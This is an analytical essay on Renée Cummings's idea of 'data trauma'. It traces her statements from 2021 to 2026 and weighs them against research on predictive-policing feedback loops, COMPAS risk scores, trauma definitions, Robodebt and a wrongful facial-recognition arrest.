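# Renée Cummings's concept of "data trauma" and its use in AI ethics

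## What Renée Cummings means by "data trauma"

Data trauma is Renée Cummings's term for the harm that records of past discrimination cause in the present when organisations build algorithms on them. Cummings is a criminologist and a professor of practice in data science at the University of Virginia (UVA). She holds that individuals, families and whole communities feel this harm, and that it can pass from one generation to the next. Her fullest account of the idea is *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Cummings, 2023), a three-page written statement to the US Senate. She also discusses it in slides, talks and interviews, but this material does not amount to a developed theory.

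Cummings often uses criminal courts as an example. Some US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. UVA School of Data Science's *Data Ethicist Renée Cummings Finds Global Audience Promoting Ethical AI* reports that in November 2022 she told an audience in Grand Rapids, Michigan, about an investigation of such software by the news organisation ProPublica. By her account, Black Americans were overrepresented in the software's historical data, Black defendants received higher risk scores, and the scores influenced decisions about bail and trials. Suppose police once patrolled a Black neighbourhood more heavily than a white one and so made more arrests there. Software built on those arrests rates a young man from the neighbourhood as high risk. A judge keeps him in jail until his trial, he loses his job, and his children go without him for months. In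 Cummings's terms, the old arrests have done new harm to him and his family. How often real systems work this way is an empirical question, and the answer is partly disputed.

### Cummings's career and the terms she uses

Cummings came to AI from outside technology. In Pondering AI's *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings*, a podcast episode from about 2021, she described starting out as a journalist and broadcaster, moving into marketing and fashion, and then taking a joint master's degree in substance abuse therapy and education. As a therapist, she worked with people who had accepted treatment in place of a prison sentence. The connection she saw between addiction and crime led her to John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York, where she became a criminologist and criminal psychologist and took a certificate in terrorism studies. She then spent about fifteen years working with police,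 much of it training officers to reduce homicides and gang violence. During her work in the justice system, she came across the tools that courts and prison authorities were using in sentencing and parole, and she wanted to know what data went into them and who had made them. She thought the tools were opaque and interfered with due process, a person's right to fair procedure.

The word "trauma" comes from this earlier career. WASTC's *Renee Cummings* (2020), a speaker biography, begins its summary of her experience with "trauma-informed justice interventions" and goes on to therapeutic jurisprudence, the study of how law and legal procedure affect the mental well-being of the people involved. The summary does not mention data trauma. A later, undated profile from the UVA School of Data Science, where she had been the first "data activist in residence", lists it among her research subjects,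 along with data justice and algorithmic policing.

Historical data are records of past events and decisions, such as arrests or loan refusals, that developers use to build a model. An algorithmic decision-making system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people to make or influence decisions about them. One type is the risk assessment tool, which courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date.

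Two more terms come from psychology. Intergenerational trauma refers to the effects of trauma on the descendants of those who suffered it. Institutional betrayal is harm an institution does to people who trust or depend on it, as when a hospital mistreats its patients. Cummings also often speaks of a trauma-informed approach, which means assuming that some of a service's users have suffered trauma and running the service so that it does not cause more.

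### Before the term: 2021 and 2022

Cummings stated the first half of the idea in the 2021 Pondering AI podcast, though she did not yet speak of data trauma. She said the trouble with algorithmic decision-making systems lay in "using historic data and really creating a future that looks like the past". Her example was policing, where much crime data comes from communities that police already patrol too heavily, so a system built on it continues an old, biased approach and makes it look new.

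The other half, about trauma, came in another podcast, Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, & the Rule of Law*, dated 29 July 2021. Cummings argued there that data come with a history, "and that is the history of the powerful", so developers who build new tools on old data sets may not be creating new technology at all. She later said people should understand that data are political, economic and cultural, and that in them "there could be the transmission of intergenerational trauma and pain". She did not name the idea in that passage, and she presented it as a possibility. By 2023 she was writing that "we continue to see" such transmission, but she cited no new evidence for this stronger claim.

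It is uncertain when she first used the exact term. She lectured at Columbia University on 6 October 2021, but the announcement, Columbia University's *Renée Cummings* (2021), has no abstract and gives only the name of the lecture series, "Race + Data Science". There is a video of her talk at Grand Valley State University in Michigan on 14 November 2022, Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Disrupting Data Injustice*. She may have used the term on either occasion. The UVA School of Data Science report on her Grand Rapids visit that month quotes her on a "trauma-informed approach" and on how "different communities experience data differently", but does not include the term. The earliest dated document known to contain it is from eleven months later.

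### The slides of October 2023

That document, *Artificial Intelligence* (Cummings, 2023), is a 26-slide deck on Trinity Washington University's website. Two of its slides have the heading "Data Trauma". On the first, Cummings wrote that data trauma "is what happens to you and what happens inside you". Below that, she repeated the Grand Rapids sentence about communities experiencing data differently, now as part of a definition, and added a line she has used ever since, that data "don't have the luxury of historical amnesia". On the second, she described data trauma as "past decisions trapped in the memory of data" and added that data can resolve big social questions while opening big social wounds. Across the two slides, the term covers an event in a person's life, an effect on the person's mind or body, and a feature of a data set.

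Both slides show scenes from the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had, and it withheld penicillin even after that had become the standard cure. The study strongly supports the word "trauma", but it fits Cummings's claim about algorithms poorly, because no algorithm was involved and nobody reused old records to make a new decision. The doctors harmed the men while collecting the data. Tuskegee is a much better illustration of her next slide's heading, "Institutional Betrayal", under which she listed data bias, data discrimination, data marginalization, data profiling and data victimization.

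The deck also includes the court example. Near the beginning, Cummings cited the ProPublica investigation under the title "A Troublesome Inheritance", subtitled "The Hidden Effects of Historical Data". She did not explicitly connect that inheritance with the trauma, which appears twelve slides later.

### The Senate statement of December 2023

Two months afterwards Cummings wrote to one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings at which US senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, took advice on AI from outside experts. The meeting of 6 December 2023 had the title "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In her statement Cummings tied data trauma to "algorithmic injustice and institutional betrayal" and ran several assertions together in a few sentences. Taken apart, they are these:

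- Data sets retain past decisions. They "do not have the luxury of historical amnesia".
- Algorithms act on what the data sets retain. Surveillance technologies track and "terrorize" people, and decision-making systems deny them access, opportunities, resources and services.
- People suffer harm as a result, in "our brains, bodies, families, and communities".
- The harm passes between generations. Cummings calls this "the intergenerational transmission of data trauma".

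The claims differ in kind, and a reader can accept some without the rest. In the first, "memory" and "amnesia" are metaphors. For example, if a bank refused a loan in 1975 because of the applicant's race, the file shows a refusal, and a model trained on such files will treat that refusal as a fact about who deserves credit. The second claim combines two things that work differently. A system that denies loans based on old files needs historical data to cause harm, but a camera network can frighten the people under it on its first day.

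The third claim moves from unfairness to injury. A wrongly refused loan is unjust even if it doesn't traumatize the applicant or harm their health. Cummings gave the senators no cases, figures or references for this claim. She proposed including technology in research on poly-victimization (the study of people who suffer several kinds of victimization) and using that research to examine the "potentially lifelong biopsychosocial impacts" of AI. Her proposal suggests that most of the evidence had yet to be gathered.

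The fourth claim is the least clear, because "transmission" can mean two things. In the usual sense of intergenerational trauma, something happens to parents and the effects show in their children. In Cummings's sentence, the trauma passes "through surveillance technologies" and decision-making systems. On that reading, a bank might refuse a man a loan partly because of how banks treated people like his grandfather. The man would suffer an injury of his own, without inheriting anything from his grandfather's mind or body. Both kinds of transmission could happen in one family, but evidence for the first would not establish the second.

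### Generative trauma and the doomsday forum

In the same statement Cummings introduced a companion term, "generative trauma", for the ways in which generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound and video) can traumatise or retraumatise people. She wrote that it can do this to "not only vulnerable groups but society at large", at scale and with "unimaginable speed". She gave no example of generative trauma, but earlier in the statement she had named child sexual abuse, gender-based violence, harassment, hate speech and extremism as risks that generative AI amplifies. A forged sexual image of a schoolgirl would be a natural example. Unlike data trauma, which depends on history, this harm could occur even if the girl belonged to no group that institutions had mistreated and the image drew on no old records.

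Cummings opened with the doomsday forum's own worries, including unforeseen abilities in AI systems and algorithms that go rogue. She then turned to people whom algorithms, in her view, were already hurting, and wrote that the discussion had lacked one word, "trauma". She clearly wanted present "casualties of algorithmic injustice" counted among the risks of AI. She also made a practical request for a trauma-informed approach to auditing, stress testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its faults. Developers use such methods to look for dangerous abilities as well as bias.

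She also suggested a more direct link, writing that study of the two kinds of trauma would help people to explore "Generative Terror", under which she grouped the distortion of reality, extremism, "the apocalyptic imagination" and fantasies of cataclysmic destruction. This idea seems to draw on her study of terrorism, and violent people may find encouragement in what generative AI gives them. But she gave the link only one sentence, and it applies only to catastrophes that people cause deliberately. The "alignment" in the forum's title refers to keeping AI systems to the aims that humans intend for them, and research on the suffering of people with unfair risk scores has little to offer on that problem. The case for hearing Cummings at such a meeting rests mainly on the harms she thought were already happening.

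### Talks and interviews since 2024

Cummings gave her plainest explanation of the term in Cardinal News' *If we want AI to work fairly we all need to get* (2024), an April interview before a lecture at Roanoke College in Virginia. When the reporter asked how she reached people who felt that the medical community had mistreated them, she said that data trauma "looks at the ways in which institutions have betrayed particular communities". She added that many people believe that data sets, and the way others use them to make decisions, have caused extraordinary trauma in their lives, and that a lot of people had been contacting her to share their experiences. Her lecture that evening again touched on Tuskegee.

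These reports are the closest thing to evidence in Cummings's own statements, and they deserve some weight because people who feel an injury are often the first to know of it. However, she gave no number and described no individual case. Such reports would also not be enough to show that an algorithm caused the distress. Someone turned down by a bank seldom knows whether a model, a clerk or a fixed rule made the decision, let alone which records were used.

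In two talks at the end of 2024, Cummings used the idea of data trauma much more than the term. Anuli Akanegbu, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, attended the Data for Black Lives conference in Miami. She reported in *Imagining Alternatives* (Akanegbu, 2025) that Cummings told the opening session that "data sets do not forget" and asked whether people were using new technologies to modernise old racial typologies. Cummings had put the same question on a slide in October 2023. In December 2024 she spoke to designers in Macau, at an event covered by Fortune (2024). Data trauma does not come up in the transcript of that talk, Dailymotion's *Renée Cummings, Assistant Professor of the Practice in Data Science*. She spoke instead about legacy and data provenance, and urged designers to ask where their data came from.

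In Macau, Cummings complicated the line about amnesia by saying that designers sometimes work with data that lack "critical pieces to the stories that need to be told". Records can keep some facts and omit others. An arrest record, for example, preserves the arrest but usually leaves out why the officer was on that street. This account describes the problem better than the metaphor of memory does, because a developer might correct for the old prejudice if it were visible in the file, but the file holds only the outcome.

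In the 2026 Pondering AI episode *Ethical Imagination with Renée Cummings*, five years after her earlier appearance on the podcast, Cummings may have extended the term to data workers. She spoke of workers who risk their mental health sifting through toxic content, and immediately afterwards of "questions around data trauma that I speak so much about". It is unclear from the transcript whether she meant that these workers suffer from data trauma or only that the two subjects belong in the same conversation. If she meant the former, the term now covers people harmed directly by the content of data, even when the data contains no record of past injustice and is not used to make decisions about them.

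Cummings has also broadened her account of who is at risk. She told Pondering AI that when discussions of vulnerable groups began, "we were speaking about Black, Brown, and poor", but that the phrase now "means all of us", since age, gender, sexuality, place or type of work can expose anyone. This broader view fits generative trauma and her recent concern with children who become attached to chatbots. It fits data trauma less well, which began as a claim that communities experience data differently because institutions have treated them differently. If everyone is vulnerable in the same sense, that history no longer explains who is vulnerable. She could answer that everyone is exposed but some people far more than others, which would be consistent with most of what she has said.

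In the same conversation, Cummings made a more concrete version of her claim about generations. She said that algorithms can take a child from a family, put someone in prison, or deny a person a loan, a scholarship or a home, which are things people use to build "our generational wealth". A family that cannot buy a house, for example, cannot leave one to its children. This kind of harm reaches the next generation whether or not trauma can be inherited, and it is much easier to measure than inherited trauma.

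### What the term refers to

Cummings uses "data trauma" for at least three different things, sometimes on the same page. When she wrote to the Senate of "the intergenerational trauma trapped in the memory of historic data sets", the trauma was a property of the records. When she wrote of "data trauma deployed through algorithms", it was part of a process that runs from old files to new decisions. When she wrote of "increasing cases of data trauma", she meant injuries that can be counted, like cases of a disease. In the Cardinal News interview, it is also a subject of study that "looks at" what institutions have done.

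Speakers often use one word for both a cause and its effect, which does little harm in a lecture but matters when somebody tries to test the idea or act on it. A historian could look for trauma as a property of data by studying the records and the circumstances in which officials made them, and might find it in an archive that no computer has ever processed. Studying trauma as a process requires tracing particular records into a particular model and then to the decisions it produces. Only trauma as an injury requires examining or interviewing the people concerned. Finding racist arrest records in a training set therefore does not establish that anyone was injured, nor does finding an injured person identify the data set responsible.

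The most workable reading treats biased records as the cause, algorithmic decisions as the route, and "data trauma" as the resulting harm. Cummings has not made this distinction herself, and it excludes two of her own examples. The men at Tuskegee were harmed by doctors, decades before anyone could have fed their records to an algorithm, and the workers who sift toxic content are harmed by what they have to look at.

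## How past decisions pass into an algorithm's output

For old discrimination to do new harm in the way Cummings describes, it has to survive several steps between a past decision and a present one. In policing, the steps are these:

1. Officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another.
2. They record the offences they find, so the files contain more offences from that neighbourhood.
3. A developer has no direct measure of offending and uses the files as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest.
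4. The model learns that the neighbourhood has more crime.
5. Commanders send more officers there, and those officers produce new records.

Most of the trouble comes from using arrest records as a proxy for crime. Police are more likely to learn of some crimes than others, and this likelihood varies with race, sex and age. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), several studies have found that relying on arrest records can worsen racial bias for this reason. A model can predict the records very well and still be wrong about what people do. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wrote that software built on police files predicts "future policing, not future crime".

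### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a year. The police have 20 patrols in North and 10 in South, and each patrol records two offences, so the files show 40 offences in North and 20 in South. The next year, commanders divide the patrols in proportion to recorded crime. North gets 20, South gets 10, and the files again show 40 and 20. The 2:1 gap can last indefinitely although offending is equal, even after every officer who was prejudiced against North has left.

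The gap widens if commanders send all extra patrols to the district with the higher count. Ten more patrols raise North's recorded total to 60, and another ten raise it to 80, while South's stays at 20. Each year's figures seem to confirm the previous year's decision.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved results of this kind using an urn of coloured balls as a model. Each colour stands for a district and each ball for a recorded crime. Each day, a single officer goes to the district whose colour matches a ball drawn at random. The ball goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When the districts have equal crime rates, each colour's long-run share is random, with a beta distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with 40 balls for North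 and 20 for South, North's share will probably settle near two-thirds, with under a 1% chance of ending at a half or less. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the district with the higher rate.

Those results assume that police learn of crimes only by finding them. Residents also report crimes, and Ensign and colleagues showed that reports weaken the loop without removing it. For example, if the true crime rates in the two districts are 10% and 20%, and reports count as much as officers' discoveries, their formula gives the second district about 73% of the patrols, although its share of crime would justify 67%. The distortion is much milder than it would be without reports, but this depends on residents reporting crime equally readily in both districts, and people who distrust the police may be less willing to report it.

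### Tainted records and predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed such systems during periods for which official investigations, court-monitored settlements or similar agreements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from those periods were available to the systems. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. Secrecy by police departments and software vendors usually kept the researchers from establishing whether the systems used the data, so the study shows a widespread risk rather than nine proven cases.

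Chicago comes closest to a proven case. Its police had a list that scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of the variables came from arrests, not convictions, and the US Justice Department had found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct by the city's police that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under thirty had a score. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the list and found that it had not reduced gun violence.

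Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, was on an early version of the list. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander came to his home in late 2013 to warn him against committing further crimes, although he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. In his case, records led directly to an official's action against a particular person; Cummings's own statements include no such example.

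Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

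A second simulation assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places kept growing.

Oakland never deployed the system, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Company representative MacDonald told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that PredPol left it out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to the 2:1 figure as a description of PredPol in use, but the company also concedes the main point, that some police records are too skewed to serve as a proxy. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, the researchers replied that they had chosen drug crime because an independent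 measure existed, and that the feedback result does not depend on their estimates of drug use being right.

PredPol's founders later ran their own study in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that police arrested people of colour at about the same overall rate whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it does not show that either was fair.

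*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older practice of sending officers where recent crime has been densest. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. On most measures, though, its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used records of aggravated assault, but in most settings they drifted towards white neighbourhoods when it used all recorded crimes.

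The Baltimore result counts against the assumption that feedback always falls on the group that police mistreated in the past. It offers little evidence about the mistreatment itself, because Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had occurred. Their simulation measures the bias that the loop adds but not the bias already in the records, which is Cummings's main concern.

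### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The court software in the ProPublica investigation that Cummings cites is COMPAS, made by a company then called Northpointe. In 2016, ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to compare defendants' scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) recount in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe reanalysed the data and defended the tool using a different standard, predictive parity, which requires that a given rating be right equally often for each group.

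Both sides could be correct. Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants from North and 100 from South, and police later rearrest 50 of the first hundred and 25 of the second:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk and later rearrested | 40 | 20 |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Everyone not rearrested | 50 | 75 |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a high-risk rating | 40% | 13% |

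In both districts, two in three high-risk ratings are correct, which satisfies Northpointe's standard. But among people who are not rearrested, those from North are three times as likely as those from the other district to have been rated high-risk, the kind of gap ProPublica found. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in judicial decisions, explains that a tool generally cannot meet Northpointe's standard and also avoid this gap when the groups have different rates of rearrest.

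The reason the rates differ matters more for Cummings's claim, and the arithmetic does not show it. If people from both districts reoffend equally often but police catch twice as many in North, the difference between 50 and 25 comes from policing. The tool would still meet Northpointe's standard, because that standard checks the ratings against the same skewed arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

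Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used three statistical methods to compare people with similar recorded characteristics in the COMPAS data. They found that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than other people's, and Hispanic people's were 5% to 9% higher. They also concluded that models of this type add to the bias in their data. They describe race as a cause of the higher scores, but risk assessment tools do not take race as an input, so race presumably affects scores through correlated characteristics that the comparison did not fully capture. Address is an obvious candidate. California requires pretrial risk levels to be published by ZIP code, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) interprets this as a sign of the state's concern about such indirect bias.

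*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), another recent analysis of the same data, is less damning. It reports no racial disparity in reoffending within risk groups over short follow-up periods, and suggests that housing, employment and social support may shape what happens later. If so, some past injustice carries into the present through people's circumstances rather than through faulty records. A man who lacks steady housing because of discrimination may really be more likely to miss a court date. A score that reflects this would be accurate but would still penalize him for the effects of discrimination, and correcting the records would not help him.

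### Whether the officials are worse

The strongest objection to Cummings's account is that courts and police departments discriminated before they had software, and a model trained on their records may be fairer than they are. The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the researchers could compare their decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, which helped the researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

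The judges were inconsistent, releasing defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In the simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, which depends much less on where police patrol than rearrest does. This choice of proxy may partly explain why the algorithm did well.

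These gains came from a purpose-built model in a simulation, and the tools that courts use have a weaker record. One study in the review found that the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool, produced more false alarms about reoffending than judges did on their own. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. However, their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them, and this held across racial groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

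That conclusion weakens the last step of the chain in court, where a judge can ignore a score. It applies less to patrols, which software can direct every day. It also doesn't resolve a problem specific to jail. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released, so when a wrong high-risk score leads to detention, there is no record of the mistake.

Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor at Boston University, says that an algorithm less biased than the decision-maker should in theory lead to fewer Black and Indigenous people in prison, but that algorithms can discriminate too (*Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate*, Route Fifty, reprinted from Futurity). This is compatible with Cummings's idea that data carry injustice forward, since a model may pass on less injustice than a judge would and still pass on some. Cummings asked the Senate for audits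 of these systems, which makes most sense if some of them are worth keeping.

### People missing from the data

Cummings tends to treat two faults in data as one. Arrest files can contain too much about a group because police have watched it too closely, while other data sets contain too little about a group because nobody collected its data. She has illustrated the shortage by saying that facial recognition data is 77.4% male and 94.6% lighter-skinned, but the origin of these figures is unclear, so they are better not treated as evidence. The general problem is well documented. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that facial recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned people. Technical improvements have since narrowed some of the gaps, but researchers still dispute how fair the systems are in practice.

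Missing data and skewed records need different remedies. More photographs of darker-skinned women would probably help a system recognise them, whereas more arrest records from an over-patrolled district would only reinforce a false impression of it. A shortage of photographs also may not result from any past decision about the people missing, since a developer may simply have collected pictures of celebrities.

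Sometimes, however, data are missing because of past mistreatment. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, used a computer model to simulate how this could happen in medicine. In the model, people remember deaths that they blame on poor care, so they trust doctors less and fewer of them go for screening. Developers then have fewer samples with which to train a diagnostic algorithm. The algorithm misses more illness, which leads to more deaths and more distrust. The model starts Black Americans with lower trust and a stronger memory of such deaths, partly because of the Tuskegee study. It therefore connects Tuskegee to algorithms, which Cummings's slides did not do, although the memory in this model is held by people rather than stored in data.

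When Kuhlberg and colleagues simulated a campaign that raised screening by 15%, the share of Black Americans receiving treatment rose by only about 2%, because neither the algorithm nor access to care had improved. In the simulation, Black patients whose illness the algorithm missed were also less likely to come back for a second opinion, so fewer of its mistakes were discovered. As a result, the algorithm appeared to work better for Black patients than for white patients when it worked worse, and developers who trusted those results would stop collecting Black patients' data too soon.

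A handful of participants developed the model over a series of video calls. They assumed, from personal experience, that people take twice as long to forget a death as to forget good treatment. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in any real health system.

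## Whether the harm amounts to trauma

Two definitions of trauma commonly used in the United States lead to different conclusions about whether the harm of an unfair decision amounts to trauma.

### Two definitions of trauma

The narrower, clinical definition comes from the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration reproduces the criteria in *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014). A patient must first have been exposed to "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence". That can mean experiencing it, seeing it in person, learning that it happened to a relative or close friend, or repeatedly facing its details at work.

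The patient must then have at least one symptom of intrusion, such as flashbacks, and one of avoidance. The criteria also require at least two changes in thinking or mood, such as lasting shame or a belief that nobody can be trusted, and two signs of heightened arousal, such as constant watchfulness or poor sleep. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or impairment.

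Without the exposure, no amount of distress counts as PTSD. Pai, Suris and North explain in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* (2017) that divorce and job loss do not qualify because they pose no immediate threat to life or body. A refused loan would fail to qualify for the same reason. An applicant who became ill after a refusal might instead have adjustment disorder, which DSM-5 places in the same category as PTSD.

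SAMHSA (2014) wrote the broader definition for public services, including courts, schools and child welfare agencies. It defines trauma as the result of an event or set of circumstances that a person experiences as harmful or life-threatening and that has lasting adverse effects on their functioning or well-being. The harm can be solely emotional. The same event may traumatise one person and not another. Feelings of humiliation, betrayal and powerlessness often shape how a person experiences the event. SAMHSA also describes public institutions as often "trauma-inducing", citing intimidating practices in criminal justice among its examples.

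This is much closer to what Cummings describes, although her Senate statement cites neither definition. The harms she has discussed would probably divide as follows:

| Harm | Clinical exposure (DSM-5) | Broader definition (SAMHSA), if the effects last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest at gunpoint | Probably | Yes |
| Months in jail after a wrong risk score | Only if the person suffers or sees serious violence, or a threat of it | Yes |
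| Wrongful removal of a child | Usually not | Yes |
| Refused loan, home or scholarship | No | Possibly |
| Constant camera surveillance | Not without a threat of violence | Possibly |
| Sifting violent content for a living | Probably | Yes |

A "yes" under DSM-5 means only that a diagnosis is possible, since many people go through such events without developing PTSD.

The clinical definition fits some of Cummings's examples better than others. Content workers probably qualify, because DSM-5 counts disturbing images on a screen when viewing them is part of a job. Pai and colleagues report that DSM-5 limits medical trauma to sudden catastrophes, so on a literal reading the men in the Tuskegee study might not qualify, even though some of them died of syphilis. That would be a poor reason to think the study did little harm, because DSM-5 is meant for diagnosing patients, not for ranking injustices.

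### Police stops and trauma symptoms

The best measurements of distress come from research on policing. In 2014, Amanda Geller and colleagues published a telephone survey of 1,261 young men in New York City. Men who reported more police stops, and more intrusive ones, also reported more symptoms of trauma and anxiety. A single survey cannot show whether the stops or the symptoms came first. A man who was already anxious might behave in ways that attract police attention, or remember his stops more vividly.

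Geller, Fagan and Tyler (2018), in *Police Contact and Mental Health*, partly addressed this problem by surveying 717 young men twice in neighbourhoods with the city's highest rates of stops. After controlling for each man's mental health and police contact at the first survey, they found that both the number and the intensity of recent stops were still associated with more PTSD symptoms. What officers did during a stop may have mattered more than the number of stops. Another event between the surveys, such as an outbreak of violence on a man's street, could have raised both his symptoms and his chance of being stopped. The surveys also counted symptoms rather than diagnosing PTSD, and an ordinary stop might not be a qualifying event for that diagnosis.

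Other studies support this. In *Police stops to reduce crime*, Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023) pooled the available research and found that people stopped by police had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem. If 20 in 100 people who had not been stopped had such a problem, about 27 in 100 of those who had been stopped would have one. The association was stronger for young people. However, many of the studies could not establish whether the stop or the problem came first, and there was too little data to compare racial groups.

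The evidence for Cummings's claim about communities is mixed. Petersen and colleagues found no effect of stops on attitudes to the police across whole neighbourhoods and suggested that the damage may be limited to the people stopped. This finding concerns attitudes rather than health. *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, a 2025 paper on how onlookers judge police behaviour, cites research in which second-hand experience of policing also harmed mental health. One review it describes covered 11 studies of Black Americans, six of which found a statistically significant link between police encounters and poor mental health.

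All this research measures the effects of police contact, whatever prompted it. If biased software sends more patrols to a district, and those patrols make more intrusive stops, residents will probably have more symptoms. That conclusion combines two separate bodies of evidence, because Geller and colleagues did not study stops prompted by software.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer case of an automated decision causing severe distress. The government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would spread her pay over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would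 appear to have been earning while on benefits, and the government would send her a bill.

According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the scheme affected more than half a million people between 2016 and 2019, when a court ruled it illegal. Some took out loans or sold their cars to pay debts they did not owe. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme had caused suicides. Commissioner Catherine Holmes said it was also "responsible for heartbreak and harm" to the families of those who died, according to the news agency AAP. The Australian Computer Society's news site, ACS, quoted the report's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

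The commission considered 1,092 submissions and heard from 115 witnesses. Such evidence can show what happened to particular people and what officials knew, but not how common trauma was among everyone who received a bill, because people with bad experiences had more reason to come forward. The commission also used "traumatised" in a general sense and did not clinically assess the half a million people involved.

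Robodebt supports only part of Cummings's account. It shows that a wrong automated decision can do grave and lasting harm, even when the harm begins with a letter about money. But the fault lay in a crude formula, so the scheme could cause harm even with accurate tax records and without biased records of past decisions. Officials also contributed to the harm by choosing the formula, demanding payment within weeks and, as AAP reported, not responding to the deaths with a wider review of whether the debts were lawful.

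### The arrest of Angela Lipps

A recent American case comes closer to the clinical definition. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was looking after four young children. Police in North Dakota wanted her for bank fraud after facial recognition software matched a suspect's fake identity card to her photograph on social media. She spent about six months in jail, until bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

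Lipps sued the city of Fargo and a detective in September 2026. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, quotes her complaint, in which she alleges "continuing trauma, anxiety and panic attacks" that persist despite treatment, and says she no longer trusts strangers and constantly fears for her safety. An arrest at gunpoint probably counts as a threat of death or serious injury, and several of these symptoms resemble those in DSM-5. Her account would clearly amount to trauma under SAMHSA's definition. However, it remains an allegation in a lawsuit, and the passages Ratanpal quotes do not mention a PTSD diagnosis.

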